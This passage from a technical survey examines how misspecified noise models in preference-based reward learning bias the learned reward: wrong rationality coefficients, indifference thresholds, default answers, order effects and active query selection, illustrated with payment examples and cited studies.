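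*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), an economics paper, examines whether people choose as standard logit models assume, with probabilities that depend only on the options' positions on a utility scale. Some pairs may be hard to compare even when one option is much better, and then the losses from mistakes could be much larger than these models imply. Pooling people with different preferences can create the same pattern in the data, and the paper finds that such differences alone explain the observed deviations well. This finding gives some reason to trust the logit assumption when a learner questions one person, but little when it fits a single reward to answers from many people.

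Even when everyone in a crowd shares the same reward, no single β fits their combined answers if some people are noisier than others. If half the answers come from someone with β = 0.5 and half from someone with β = 4, the combined answers look like those of one person with β = 2.25 near a tie, but β = 0.93 at Δ = 2.

A learner can do better if it knows who gave each answer. If two people share weights w, their answers reveal β₁w and β₂w, and the ratio of the two lengths is β₁/β₂. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) identifies such ratios without calibration data and reports that assuming equal rationality makes the estimated utilities inaccurate. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali et al., 2026) extends the idea to experts who consistently prefer the worse option and therefore have a negative coefficient. If the experts' comparisons overlap enough and the largest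 coefficient has size one, the answers determine the reward up to an added constant and a possible reversal of sign. A reversed reward would train the system to do the opposite of what people want, so the method depends on reliable experts outnumbering adversarial ones. In synthetic tests where they did, it found the right sign about 99 per cent of the time.

Noise can also depend on the annotator's context. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models the coefficient as a function of that context and estimates the function jointly with the reward.

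### Overconfidence when β̂ is too high

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct study of a wrong β̂ in reward learning. It advises researchers without a good estimate of β to err on the low side, and supports this with three propositions.

One claim is that if a person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever the value of β̂, so a low β̂ does no harm. The proof has a gap, because it relies on the true reward ranking the chosen option highest, but another reward may favour that option by a wider margin and so make the choice more likely. For example, a perfectly consistent customer with a price of $9 accepts $10. With β̂ = 1, acceptance has probability 0.73 if the price is $9 but 0.88 if it is $8, so $9 is not the maximum-likelihood estimate. A weaker claim does hold for comparisons.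 If the person never errs, the true reward gives every answer a probability of at least one half.

According to another proposition, the robot grows more confident as β̂ rises. At β̂ = 0 an answer changes nothing, so a uniform prior stays uniform. As β̂ grows without limit, the posterior probability of every reward function under which the chosen option was not the best falls to zero. The proof covers these two extremes, and confidence need not rise steadily between them. If the learner considers only $2 and $9.90 and the customer accepts $10, the remaining uncertainty is one bit at β̂ = 0, falls to 0.93 bits at β̂ = 1, and returns to almost one bit at β̂ = 100. Still, confidence does generally rise with β̂, which matches the fourfold increase in evidence from doubling β̂ near a predicted tie.

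The remaining proposition explains why this confidence is dangerous. When a person picks an option that is worse by an amount g, the likelihood of the true reward is at most e^(−β̂g), so it falls exponentially as β̂ rises. For comparisons, the exact likelihood is σ(−β̂g):

| Utility lost by the mistake | β̂ = 1 | β̂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.401 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.0003 |

A person with a true β of 1 makes the larger mistake about one time in eight. A learner with β̂ = 4 assigns it a probability of about 1 in 3,000, so one such mistake can push the posterior probability of the true reward close to zero. Mistakes near ties are far more common, but each does little harm.

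### Simulations and a small user study

Ghosal and colleagues tested these ideas on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles. The reward function gave each of four colours a value, and these values formed a vector of length one. The learner held a posterior over 1,000 such vectors. Simulated people gave three kinds of feedback: demonstrating a path, comparing two paths, and stopping the robot partway along its path.

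For each kind of feedback, the learner received five answers to randomly chosen questions. One version assumed β̂ = 1 and another was given the true β. A third estimated β in a calibration phase, in which the simulated person gave feedback five times for each of four known reward functions. For comparisons, that estimate was off by 0.06 on average. The researchers averaged results over ten reward functions and two random seeds. Their main measure was normalised regret, which is zero if the learned reward leads to the best possible behaviour and one if the behaviour is no better than random.

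When people were much noisier than β = 1, the calibrated learner clearly outperformed the one using the default value and nearly matched the one given the true value. When people were more reliable than that, the default learner did about as well as the others on regret but worse on the squared error of the reward values.

Ghosal and colleagues say this difference arises because adding a constant to a reward can change every value without changing behaviour. Averaging may also contribute, because the learner acts on the mean of its posterior, and the mean of widely spread unit vectors has length less than one. This raises the squared error even if the direction is right.

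Several features of the design favour a low β̂. With only five answers, a cautious learner stays close to its prior, and a lasting displacement has little time to show. The fixed length limits how far an estimate can stray. Randomly chosen questions fall on both sides of the true tie, so some displacements cancel. The finding holds in this setting, but a learner that knows the unit and collects many answers on one side of a tie could do worse with a β̂ that is too low.

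Calibration also helped when the simulated people had biases that no value of β could reproduce. For demonstrations from people who were both short-sighted and too focused on extreme rewards, regret averaged 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a calibrated β̂ and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. Calibration did not help with people who were too optimistic or too pessimistic. In a separate test with short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the default learner closer to the calibrated one, while raising it to 5 made the default learner worse.

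In the user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions shown on the screen. The researchers fitted β on four of the functions and tested on the fifth. Calibration significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02), which were hard to give because the controls ran at six steps per second and the agent kept sliding. It did not significantly improve learning from comparisons (p = 0.34). Participants had unlimited time for these, knew how long each path spent on each colour, and answered almost optimally. The study therefore leaves open how much a wrong β̂ harms learning from real people's comparisons. The questions in these tests were random, and the researchers examined active selection separately.

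### Other tests of a wrong coefficient

Most of the other evidence also comes from demonstrations. In simulations for *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020), a learner with β fixed at a wrong value had about 100 times the regret of one that inferred β and the preferences together. The errors in β were substantial, because the wrong value came from a different expertise group, for example low or medium when the simulated person was an expert.

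*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested four true values of β, from random to optimal behaviour, against the same four assumed values, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. The learner's score was based on how much probability it gave to the best action compared with the demonstrator. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed the person was less reliable than they really were. Overall, slightly underestimating β was safer than overestimating it, in line with Ghosal and colleagues' results.

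*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* varied the temperature of simulated comparison labels in a small grid world. Raising it from 1 to 1.1 had no effect on performance, but raising it to 2 lowered performance. Noisier labels also carry less information, which would have made the task harder even for a learner with the correct temperature, so the test can't show how much of the loss came from the wrong assumption.

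## What a wrong assumption about indifference does

A wrong temperature changes only the steepness of the assumed choice curve, but indifference can bend or shift the curve near the tie, where an active learner asks most of its questions. An interface can offer an "about equal" answer, but the learner then needs a model of when people use it. If the interface forces a choice instead, the result depends on how undecided people choose.

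### Models with an "about equal" answer

Bıyık and colleagues used a threshold model for the simulated people who had this option. The person perceives the utility difference with some random error. They choose an option if the perceived difference in its favour exceeds the indifference threshold δ, and otherwise answer "about equal". With δ in the same units as Δ,

P(first) = σ(β(Δ − δ)), P(second) = σ(β(−Δ − δ)),

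P(about equal) = (e^(2βδ) − 1) · P(first) · P(second).

At a true tie, the chance of an "about equal" answer is tanh(βδ/2). Bıyık and colleagues set both β and δ to 1, so their simulated people called a true tie "about equal" 46 per cent of the time and picked one of the options the other 54 per cent.

Rao and Kupper published the formula in 1967. They reasoned that a judge may be unable to perceive a small difference, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (2024) applies the same model to judges who compare local wards by their rate of honour-based abuse and cannot always tell them apart.

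Davidson proposed a different model in 1970. He wanted the ratio of the two choice probabilities to stay what it is in the Bradley–Terry model, e^(βΔ), which the threshold model does not guarantee. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two choice probabilities. With β = 1 this gives

P(about equal) = ν/(ν + cosh(Δ/2)),

where ν sets how often ties occur. The table compares the models with β = δ = 1 and with ν = 0.86, which makes them agree at a true tie.

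| Δ | Threshold: P(first) | Threshold: P(second) | Threshold: P(about equal) | Davidson: P(about equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.381 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.047 | 0.222 | 0.358 |
| 4 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.186 |

As the difference between two options grows, ties become rare more slowly in Davidson's model than in the threshold model, so an "about equal" answer is weaker evidence that the options are equal. The models also differ in what happens if a learner discards such answers and fits the ordinary logistic rule to the rest. This does no harm under Davidson's model, because the remaining choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, but under the threshold model the remaining choices look too reliable. At Δ = 1, people who do choose pick the better option 81 per cent of the time, instead of the 73 per cent given by the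 logistic rule, and the learner infers a difference of 1.43 instead of 1.

### A wrong threshold

In the threshold model, the probability of "about equal" is proportional to 1/(cosh βΔ + cosh βδ). If the learner considered all differences equally likely beforehand, one such answer would leave it with an estimate of zero and a variance of

δ²/3 + π²/(3β²).

The threshold contributes the left-hand term, and perceptual noise contributes the other. A learner that assumes too small a δ therefore treats the answer as more precise evidence of equality than it is. The error is worst with reliable people, because their perceptual noise is small and the threshold accounts for most of the true variance.

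In the payment example, suppose the customer can't distinguish offers within about $2 of their price, but the learner assumes a threshold of 50 cents. The learner again considers prices of $8, $10 and $12 equally likely. It offers $10 and the customer answers "about equal".

| β per dollar | Assumed δ | Weight on $10 | Weight on $8 and on $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 (correct) | 0.441 | 0.279 each |
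| 1 | $0.50 | 0.535 | 0.233 each |
| 4 | $2.00 (correct) | 0.500 | 0.250 each |
| 4 | $0.50 | 0.994 | 0.003 each |

With β = 4, a single answer makes the learner almost certain that the price is $10, when that answer should have left half the probability on the other two prices.

Asking the same question more times doesn't remove the error. If the customer's real price is $11.80, β = 4 and the learner keeps offering $10, the customer answers "about equal" 69 per cent of the time and refuses the offer the rest of the time. A learner with the correct threshold eventually finds $11.80. A learner that assumes a threshold of 50 cents settles on $10.33, because under that assumption a difference of $1.80 is very unlikely to produce so many "about equal" answers.

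Assuming too large a threshold has the opposite effect. Suppose the price is $10.60 and the true threshold is 50 cents, but the learner assumes it is $2. The customer refuses $10 about 60 per cent of the time. Under the assumed threshold, refusals are common only when the gap is large, so the learner estimates the price at about $12.10. Overestimating and underestimating β have the same two effects when the unit is known.

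### Simulations with an unknown threshold

A learner can estimate δ along with the reward instead of fixing it. Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated people, each with a random reward function and a δ drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. One learner was given each person's δ. Another assumed only that δ wasn't negative and kept a joint posterior over it and the reward weights. A third offered no "about equal" answer. All three chose questions by information gain.

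Knowing the threshold helped, but the learner that had to estimate it still outperformed the one that forced a choice. However, the joint version scores a question by what the answer should reveal about both δ and the reward, so it may use questions to learn δ, which nobody needs for its own sake. Even a question with two identical options can have a positive score, because the frequency of "about equal" answers reveals δ. Bıyık and colleagues also derived a score that counts only information about the reward, but it takes much more computation.

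A separate experiment tested whether the option to answer "about equal" helps only by preventing wrong answers. It compared simulations that used the "about equal" answers with simulations that discarded them. Using them improved learning on the car, tossing and robot-arm tasks and made little difference for the abstract dynamical system. The answers therefore carry useful information, at least when the learner models them correctly.

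The simulations support offering the option, but they don't measure the damage from a wrong threshold. No learner held δ fixed at a wrong value, and every simulated person used the option as the threshold model predicts. In the user studies, participants always had to choose.

### Forced choices and fair guesses

The simplest assumption about undecided people who must choose is that they pick either option with equal probability. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) analysed this case in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, for people who follow the threshold model and a learner that fits the ordinary logistic rule to their choices. The probability of choosing the first option becomes P(first) + ½P(about equal), which is still one half at the true tie but rises more slowly on either side. The learner therefore underestimates the differences between options. With β = 1, the shortfall never exceeds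 log(cosh δ), which is 0.43 for δ = 1.

| True Δ | Learned Δ (δ = 1) | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 84% |
| 4 | 3.58 | 90% |

Fair guessing thus acts like extra noise that is strongest near ties. For differences up to about 1, it shrinks the learned values by about a fifth, as if β were a fifth lower than assumed. Asking only about near-ties is fairly safe under this error, because the learner could absorb most of it by shortening its weight vector. A learner that also asks easy questions would have more trouble, because no single length fits both kinds of answer.

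Recording each tie as half a win for each option gives the same curve. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that this shortcut can work well for estimating the items' strengths, though it violates the model's statistical assumptions.

Liu, Ge and Zhu propose correcting the shrinkage by including the predicted shortfall in the training objective. The correction relies on their assumption that undecided people are equally likely to choose either option. If undecided people lean towards one answer, the curve no longer passes through one half at the true tie, and correcting the size of the differences can't move it back.

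### A default answer in the payment example

An undecided customer may have a default answer, such as refusing any trade that isn't clearly worthwhile. The calculation below is an original illustration and does not come from a published study. Suppose that whenever the offer is within δ of the customer's true price, they refuse with an extra probability e:

P(accept) = σ(βΔ) − e if |Δ| < δ, and σ(βΔ) otherwise.

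The learner knows β but not about the default. If it keeps offering its current estimate of the price, it settles where the customer accepts half the time. Inside the band this requires σ(βΔ) = ½ + e, or Δ = logit(½ + e)/β, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). If that point is outside the band, acceptance stays below one half right up to the band's upper edge and then jumps above it, so the learner settles at the edge. The estimated price is therefore too high by

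the smaller of logit(½ + e)/β and δ.

Now suppose the learner spreads its offers evenly over a wide range. The best-fitting price makes the predicted number of acceptances match the actual number. The default removes a fraction e of the acceptances over a stretch 2δ wide. Raising the estimated price by one dollar lowers the predicted number of acceptances by the number of offers in a one-dollar stretch, so the estimate rises by 2δe.

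With β = 1 per dollar, δ = 50 cents and e = 0.1, the errors are about 41 cents for offers near the tie and 10 cents for evenly spread offers. Adaptive questioning makes the error four times as large, because every offer falls where the default operates. In general, the error depends on how often the learner asks where its model is wrong, and on how much the answers there can move the estimate. Other values change the comparison:

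| β per dollar | δ | e | Error from offers near the tie | Error from evenly spread offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | 0.10 | $0.41 | $0.10 |
| 1 | $0.50 | 0.20 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| 4 | $0.50 | 0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 1 | $3.00 | 0.04 | $0.16 | $0.24 |

The ratio of the two errors is about 2/(βδ) when e is small and doesn't push the estimate to the edge of the band. Querying near the tie therefore increases the error when the band is narrow compared with the ordinary noise, and reduces it when the band is wide.

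The error also depends on the shape of the response curve near indifference. *Stuck on a Plateau?*, a paper on how people judge which of two signals came first, describes a model in which people answer at chance level when the signals are too close together in time. This gives the curve a flat stretch, which a response-bias parameter moves up or down. If the customer's acceptance rate is flat at 49 per cent within 50 cents of the price on either side, it reaches one half only at the upper edge of that band. Offers near the tie then eventually produce an error of 50 cents, against 1 cent for evenly spread offers. However, a learner would need thousands of answers to distinguish 49 per cent from one half, so the ratio of 50 applies in the long run, not after 20 questions.

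In the threshold model, near-tie querying no longer amplifies the error, because noise in perception sometimes leaves the customer undecided even far from the tie, so the default moves the whole curve. If the customer always refuses when undecided, they accept with probability σ(β(Δ − δ)). This is exactly the curve of a decisive customer whose price is higher by δ, so both ways of choosing offers produce an error of δ. A less extreme default gives a similar result. With β = 1, δ = 50 cents and a customer who refuses 91 per cent of the time when undecided, the default again adds ten percentage points of refusals at the true tie, and the error is about 41 cents for both ways of choosing offers.

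### Position preferences and content defaults

Some people favour whichever option they see first. Suppose an undecided person picks the first option 60 per cent of the time. If the learner randomises the order, each option comes first in half the questions, so an undecided person chooses each one 50 per cent of the time on average. The order bias then no longer moves the estimated tie.

Randomising the order does not restore the original curve. One order shifts the curve to the left and the other shifts it to the right, so the average of the two curves is flatter than either. If each shift is 1/β, the slope at the tie falls to 79 per cent of its original value. Unless the learner records the order and fits a separate position effect, it will overestimate how noisy the person is.

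Randomising the positions of the options doesn't remove a default tied to content, because refusing the trade means the same thing whether "refuse" is on the left or the right. The learner could add a constant c to the utility of refusing, but in the payment example it would then estimate only the sum t + c. It can't separate the customer's price from their reluctance to trade unless it also asks questions in which neither option is the default.

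Separating t from c might not be necessary. Their sum, t + c, is the right number for predicting whether the customer will accept an offer, but the default makes it too high as an estimate of what would leave the customer equally well off.

### Evidence on how undecided people answer

Perception researchers have long studied forced choices between nearly equal stimuli, such as two images with similar contrast. The researchers know the physical difference between the stimuli. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue that the standard analysis contradicts itself. It assumes that people always perceive a difference when they must say which stimulus is stronger, but sometimes perceive none when they may answer "same" or "different". Researchers know that people are sometimes undecided in forced-choice tasks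 too, and often tell them to guess.

The indecision model divides the perceived difference into the regions "first", "second" and "undecided", whose boundaries need not be symmetric around zero. If the task forces a choice, an undecided person guesses, and the model treats the probability of guessing "first" as a free parameter instead of fixing it at one half.

That freedom makes forced choices hard to interpret on their own. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana show that two explanations can fit the same data almost equally well. The person may never be undecided but have a shifted boundary between "first" and "second", or may often be undecided and guess with a bias. For the customer who always refuses when undecided, the two explanations fit equally well. Repeating a question, as researchers have done with kidney-allocation choices, doesn't tell them apart, because a strong default and a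 real preference produce the same answer each time.

A simulation tested whether allowing an "undecided" answer improves parameter estimates. For each of 2,000 sets of true parameters, it generated 40 answers at each of 11 stimulus levels in each presentation order, and the parameters were then estimated from those answers. Data with the extra answer gave more accurate estimates than forced choices, including of the point where the two stimuli seem equal. Forced choices gave especially poor estimates of the boundaries of the undecided region. The simulated people followed the indecision model, so the results show that the extra answer helps if the model is right, but not that people behave this way.

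They also question the common practice of pooling answers from both presentation orders. Experiments on several senses have found that order affects performance, so a pooled curve can mix two different curves. This strengthens the case for recording the order as well as randomising it.

*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* reports evidence against the indecision model. In its experiments, people judged whether a stimulus was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. The paper compared the indecision model with a simpler signal-detection model, in which a biased person shifts a single boundary and is never undecided. The simpler model scored better on 18 of the 19 sets of answers that showed a significant decision bias, and on all 19 when compared with a version of the indecision model with symmetric boundaries. This is not surprising, because the score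 penalises extra parameters and the models can produce almost identical forced choices. The result shows that an undecided region was not needed to explain the data, but not that participants never felt undecided.

Evidence from language-model training is less direct. Liu, Ge and Zhu point to an earlier study that trained ten reward models on the same large set of human comparisons of chatbot replies. For many pairs, the average difference between the two replies' learned rewards was close to zero. In one such pair, a user wants help with a running routine. The chatbot asks what kind of running interests the user in one reply, and what kind of program they want in the other. The average difference was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models. A labeller could plausibly have no preference here, but a difference near zero can also arise when labellers have firm preferences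 that conflict, and these labellers had no way to report a tie.

Few human datasets include ties, so Liu, Ge and Zhu tested the benefit of modelling ties with labels from language models. Training with a tie model gave better results than training with the ordinary Bradley–Terry rule. No people did the labelling, so the experiment can't show whether undecided people are equally likely to pick either option.

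Chen and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers who use it often discard pairs of similar quality, which an active learner would seek out. Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they counted a pair as tied when its rewards under a model they had already trained differed only slightly.

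Adding the tied pairs to ordinary training, which treats one member of each pair as the winner, lowered performance. Adding the same pairs labelled as ties, using the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model, avoided this loss. Both versions assumed that equally good items tie half the time, which corresponds to δ = 1.10 in the threshold model with β = 1. The experiments suggest that labelling one of two nearly equal options as the winner can do harm even when the label comes from a consistent automatic measure, but they provide no evidence about what undecided people choose by default.

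## Why the mix of queries changes what a wrong model learns

Even with unlimited answers, a learner with a wrong noise model can learn different rewards from the same person depending on which questions it asks. With a correct model, it would learn the same reward from any set of questions that can distinguish the possible rewards. Halbert White set out a general theory of fitting wrong models in 1982, and *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* (Bach, 2006) extended such results to learners that choose their own data. The point is older for designed experiments, and *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Box and Draper from 1959.

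In the payment example, suppose the customer's real price is $12 and their true β is 0.5 per dollar, but the learner assumes β̂ = 1. The table shows where the estimate settles for different mixes of offers after a very large number of answers.

| Offers | Estimated price |
|---|---|
| All $10 | $11.00 |
| Three quarters $10, one quarter $14 | $11.38 |
| Half $10, half $12 | $11.59 |
| All $12 | $12.00 |
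| Half $10, half $14 | $12.00 |
| All $14 | $13.00 |

Each price in the right-hand column is the best-fitting value under that design. With β̂ = 0.5, every row would give $12.

### How each question pulls on the estimate

Let x = φ(A) − φ(B) be the feature difference between the two options, and let p(x) be the real probability that the person chooses the first one. Write y = 1 if they choose it and y = 0 if they don't. The learner looks for the weights that make the answers most likely. For one answer, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

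β̂(y − σ(β̂w·x))·x.

Over many answers to the same question, y averages p(x). The learner therefore settles on the weights w for which

E_ξ[(p(x) − σ(β̂w·x))·x] = 0,

where ξ stands for the mix of questions and E_ξ for the average over that mix. A Bayesian learner ends up at the same place, because the influence of its prior fades as answers accumulate.

The bracket is the error in the predicted answer probability, and x gives the direction in which that error moves the weights. If the person chooses the first option more often than the model predicts, the question moves w towards x. With a correct model, the true weights make every bracket zero, so the average is zero for any mix of questions. With a wrong model, no weights make the bracket zero for every possible question. The fitted weights only make the effects of the errors cancel on average over the questions asked, so a different mix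 of questions leads to different weights.

The size of the displacement also depends on how steep the assumed curve is. Write w* for the true weights and error(x) = p(x) − σ(β̂w*·x) for the prediction error that remains even when the learner has them. The total pull at the true weights is

b_ξ = E_ξ[error(x)·x],

and if the errors are small, the estimate moves by about

H⁻¹b_ξ, where H = E_ξ[β̂σ′(β̂w*·x)·xxᵀ].

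Here σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the slope of the logistic curve. The payment example has only one unknown, so the displacement is the average error in the acceptance probability divided by the average slope. This explains the earlier result for a customer who refuses by default. Near the tie, dividing the extra refusal rate of 0.1 by the slope of 0.25 gives 40 cents, close to the exact 41 cents, while evenly spread offers mostly fall where the default has no effect.

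An error of a given size in the predicted choice probability distorts the inferred utility difference least near a tie, where the choice curve is steepest. If the learner repeats one question and the person chooses the first option 60 per cent of the time when the correct weights predict 50, the inferred difference is off by 0.41/β̂. If the person chooses it 95 per cent of the time when the correct weights predict 85, it is off by 1.21/β̂. Questions near a tie therefore become dangerous for a wrong model when its errors are concentrated there, but they are not inherently the most dangerous ones.

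Data can also push the fit against the model's existing error, which can help the learner. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) call this "de-amplification" in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*.

### Errors that cancel until the learner selects

Before using a noise model, developers may check it on a reference sample and find that its errors balance out. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show why this check may not protect an active learner. They study language models that judge pairs of chatbot replies in place of people. In their setting, error(x) is the judge's probability of preferring the first reply minus the probability for the human population. If ν is the reference mix and ω(x) says how many times more common a question is among the selected questions than in the reference mix, then

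b_ξ = b_ν + E_ν[(ω(x) − 1)·error(x)·x].

The added term is zero if the learner samples questions in their reference proportions, since ω is then 1 everywhere. It can be large if the learner asks more often about pairs where the judge errs in one direction.

Suppose the reward has one feature and every pair has a feature difference of 1. The true weight is 1, so people choose the first reply 73 per cent of the time. The judge chooses it ten percentage points too often for coding questions and ten points too rarely for writing questions. If each topic makes up half the reference sample, the errors cancel and the learner recovers the true weight. If the learner selects coding pairs 80 per cent of the time, the judge's average error is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the learned weight rises to 1.33.

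The usual test of calibration checks whether, for example, people choose the first reply 70 per cent of the time among all the pairs to which the judge gives a 70 per cent probability. As Du and colleagues point out, passing this test doesn't guarantee that b_ν is zero, because a calibrated judge's errors can still correlate with a feature. Even if b_ν is zero, selection can make b_ξ non-zero.

The proposed method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, estimates the judge's bias and the human reward together. A pair may seem informative about the reward even though a change in the judge's bias would explain the answer equally well, so the method subtracts this ambiguous information from the pair's value. It also gives more weight to the parts of the reward that affect which replies a chatbot would produce.

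Du and colleagues tested the method on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a platform that collects people's preferences between chatbot replies. They used stored verdicts from 17 language-model judges, and varied the number of human labels from 32 to 512 and the number of judge labels from 256 to 1,024. They averaged the results over judges, budgets and 15 random splits of the data. Their main measure, proxy regret, compares the behaviour the learned reward would produce with the behaviour produced by a reward fitted to separate human data.

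| How the learner chose pairs | Proxy regret (× 1,000) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Entropy of the predicted answer | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimality | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Policy-weighted information, without the adjustment for bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Nuisance-adjusted design | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The adjustment reduced regret by 29 per cent compared with otherwise identical selection, and it helped in 14 of the 15 splits. It barely changed how well the model predicted human choices. Choosing pairs by entropy, which favours predicted ties, was worse than collecting no new labels. But active selection was not harmful in itself, because D-optimality also seeks informative pairs and it comfortably beat random selection.

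This experiment concerns language-model judges that may consistently favour a certain style, rather than people who may make more mistakes when tired. Every selection rule used the same estimation method, which already allowed for judge bias, so the table doesn't show what would happen to a learner that ignored the bias. The adjustment also relies on earlier data, from which the learner must find a way to represent the judge's bias. In synthetic tests with little such data, selection with the adjustment did worse than selection without it.

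### Symmetric questions protect the direction of the weights

Under some random designs, the fitted weights have the correct direction even when the assumed noise curve has the wrong shape. Paul Ruud gave conditions for this in models of discrete choice in 1983, and Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan extended the idea to a broad class of regression models in 1989.

Suppose the pool of feature differences is spread equally in all directions. Then every question has an equally common mirror image with the same true utility difference and the opposite sideways component, which is the part of the feature difference at right angles to the true weights. If the person's answers depend only on the utility difference, both questions have the same answer probability. Any model whose weights point in the true direction also predicts the same probability for both, so its two prediction errors are equal and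 their sideways pulls on the weights cancel. Only a pull along the true direction remains, and the learner can remove it by making the weight vector longer or shorter.

This works for many ways the assumed curve can be wrong. For example, the person may flip a coin when the difference is small, or a crowd with the same reward may contain both careful and careless people. It also works for a Gaussian pool with correlated features, because rescaling the features makes the pool round. In general, the average of x among questions with the same true difference Δ must be proportional to Δ.

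A learner that chooses questions at random can still get the ratio of weights wrong if the feature differences in the pool are not spread evenly in all directions. Suppose a person gives speed a weight of 3 and safety a weight of 0.8, flips a coin whenever the two options' weighted scores differ by less than 1, and otherwise follows the logistic rule with β = 1. The learner assumes the logistic rule throughout, with the correct β. If each question varies only one feature, by one unit, the learner finds the correct weight for speed but a weight of zero for safety, because the person answers every safety question by coin flip. If the feature differences were spread evenly in all directions, the same learner would find the correct speed-to-safety ratio of 3.75.

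The symmetry also gives no protection if the noise depends on something other than the utility difference. For example, a person who carelessly answers questions about packaging, or who refuses trades by default, gives different answers to mirror-image questions.

An active learner can break the symmetry even when the pool has it, because it selects questions by their predicted utility difference. Unless its estimate already points in the right direction, a question can be a predicted tie while its mirror image is not, so the learner may keep one and drop the other. Selecting by the true difference would keep or drop mirror images together and preserve the protection. Information gain also favours questions with more uncertainty about Δ, and that uncertainty can differ between mirror images too.

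Suppose another person compares options on two features and flips a coin when the options differ in value by less than 1. The true weight vector has length 6, and every feature difference has length 1. The learner's estimate points 10° away from the true direction, so the learner predicts a tie for a feature difference at 80° to the true weights. It asks equal numbers of questions at 75° and 85°, on either side of that predicted tie.

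| Angle to the true weights | True Δ | Person chooses the better option | Δ the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75° | 1.55 | 83% | 1.55 |
| 85° | 0.52 | 50% | 0 |

The learner fits the 85° question as an exact tie, so its weights end up perpendicular to that question and 5° from the true direction. More answers to these two questions will not reduce the error. Questions spread evenly in all directions would have reduced it to zero.

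### Errors that vanish at a true tie

A query at an exact true tie doesn't bias what the model learns, even if its temperature is wrong, because every β gives an even split there. Close to the tie, the error in the predicted choice probability is roughly (β − β̂)Δ/4, which shrinks in proportion to Δ.

Questions at a true tie can even reduce the error that other questions cause. When the learner offered only $10, it estimated the customer's price at $11.00. Replacing half of those offers with offers of $12, the true tie, raised the estimate to $11.59. The $12 offers add no error, and they keep the estimate closer to the correct price because the assumed curve is steep there.

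Random slips behave in a similar way. Suppose a person answers one question in ten by flipping a coin, whatever the options are. At a true tie this changes nothing. When βΔ = 0.5, a learner that ignores slips infers 0.45, 10 per cent too low. When βΔ = 4, it infers 2.65, 34 per cent too low. A learner that skips easy questions avoids most of this error.

A person's tendency to give a default answer biases the learner's estimate at the tie itself, as does a preference for whichever option comes first if the learner doesn't vary the order. The effect of querying near ties therefore depends on whether the noise model is wrong there or elsewhere, and on how close the predicted ties are to the true ones, since a wrong temperature still biases the estimate at a predicted tie that isn't a true one.

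### Importance weighting

Statisticians have a standard correction for data that over-represent some cases. Importance weighting multiplies the contribution of each answer by

weight(x) = (share of x in the target mix)/(share of x in the questions asked).

The target mix describes the cases the learner needs to handle well. The weighted pull, E_ξ[weight(x)·error(x)·x], equals the pull under the target mix, so the learner settles at the same point as if it had sampled from the target mix.

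In the payment example, suppose the target is an even mix of $10 and $14 offers, but the learner makes three quarters of its offers at $10. Without weights, its estimate is $11.38. Weighting each $10 answer by 2/3 and each $14 answer by 2 restores the estimate to $12.

However, importance weighting doesn't repair the noise model. Suppose the target is an even mix of $10 and $12 offers, and the learner makes 90 per cent of its offers at $12. Its unweighted estimate of the customer's price is $11.94. Weighting moves the estimate to $11.59, which is the best fit for the target mix but is further from the true price. Weighting is therefore right for a learner that needs to predict answers across the target cases, but it can be worse than leaving the answers unweighted when the goal is to recover the customer's price.

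Weighting can also make the estimate much less precise. Suppose near-ties make up 10 per cent of the target mix but 95 per cent of the questions. Each near-tie gets a weight of about 0.1, and each of the other questions gets a weight of 18. By the usual rule of thumb for effective sample size, 100 weighted answers give about as much precision as six unweighted ones. Most of the influence goes to the five questions that aren't near-ties, which are easy ones whose answers the learner could mostly have predicted.

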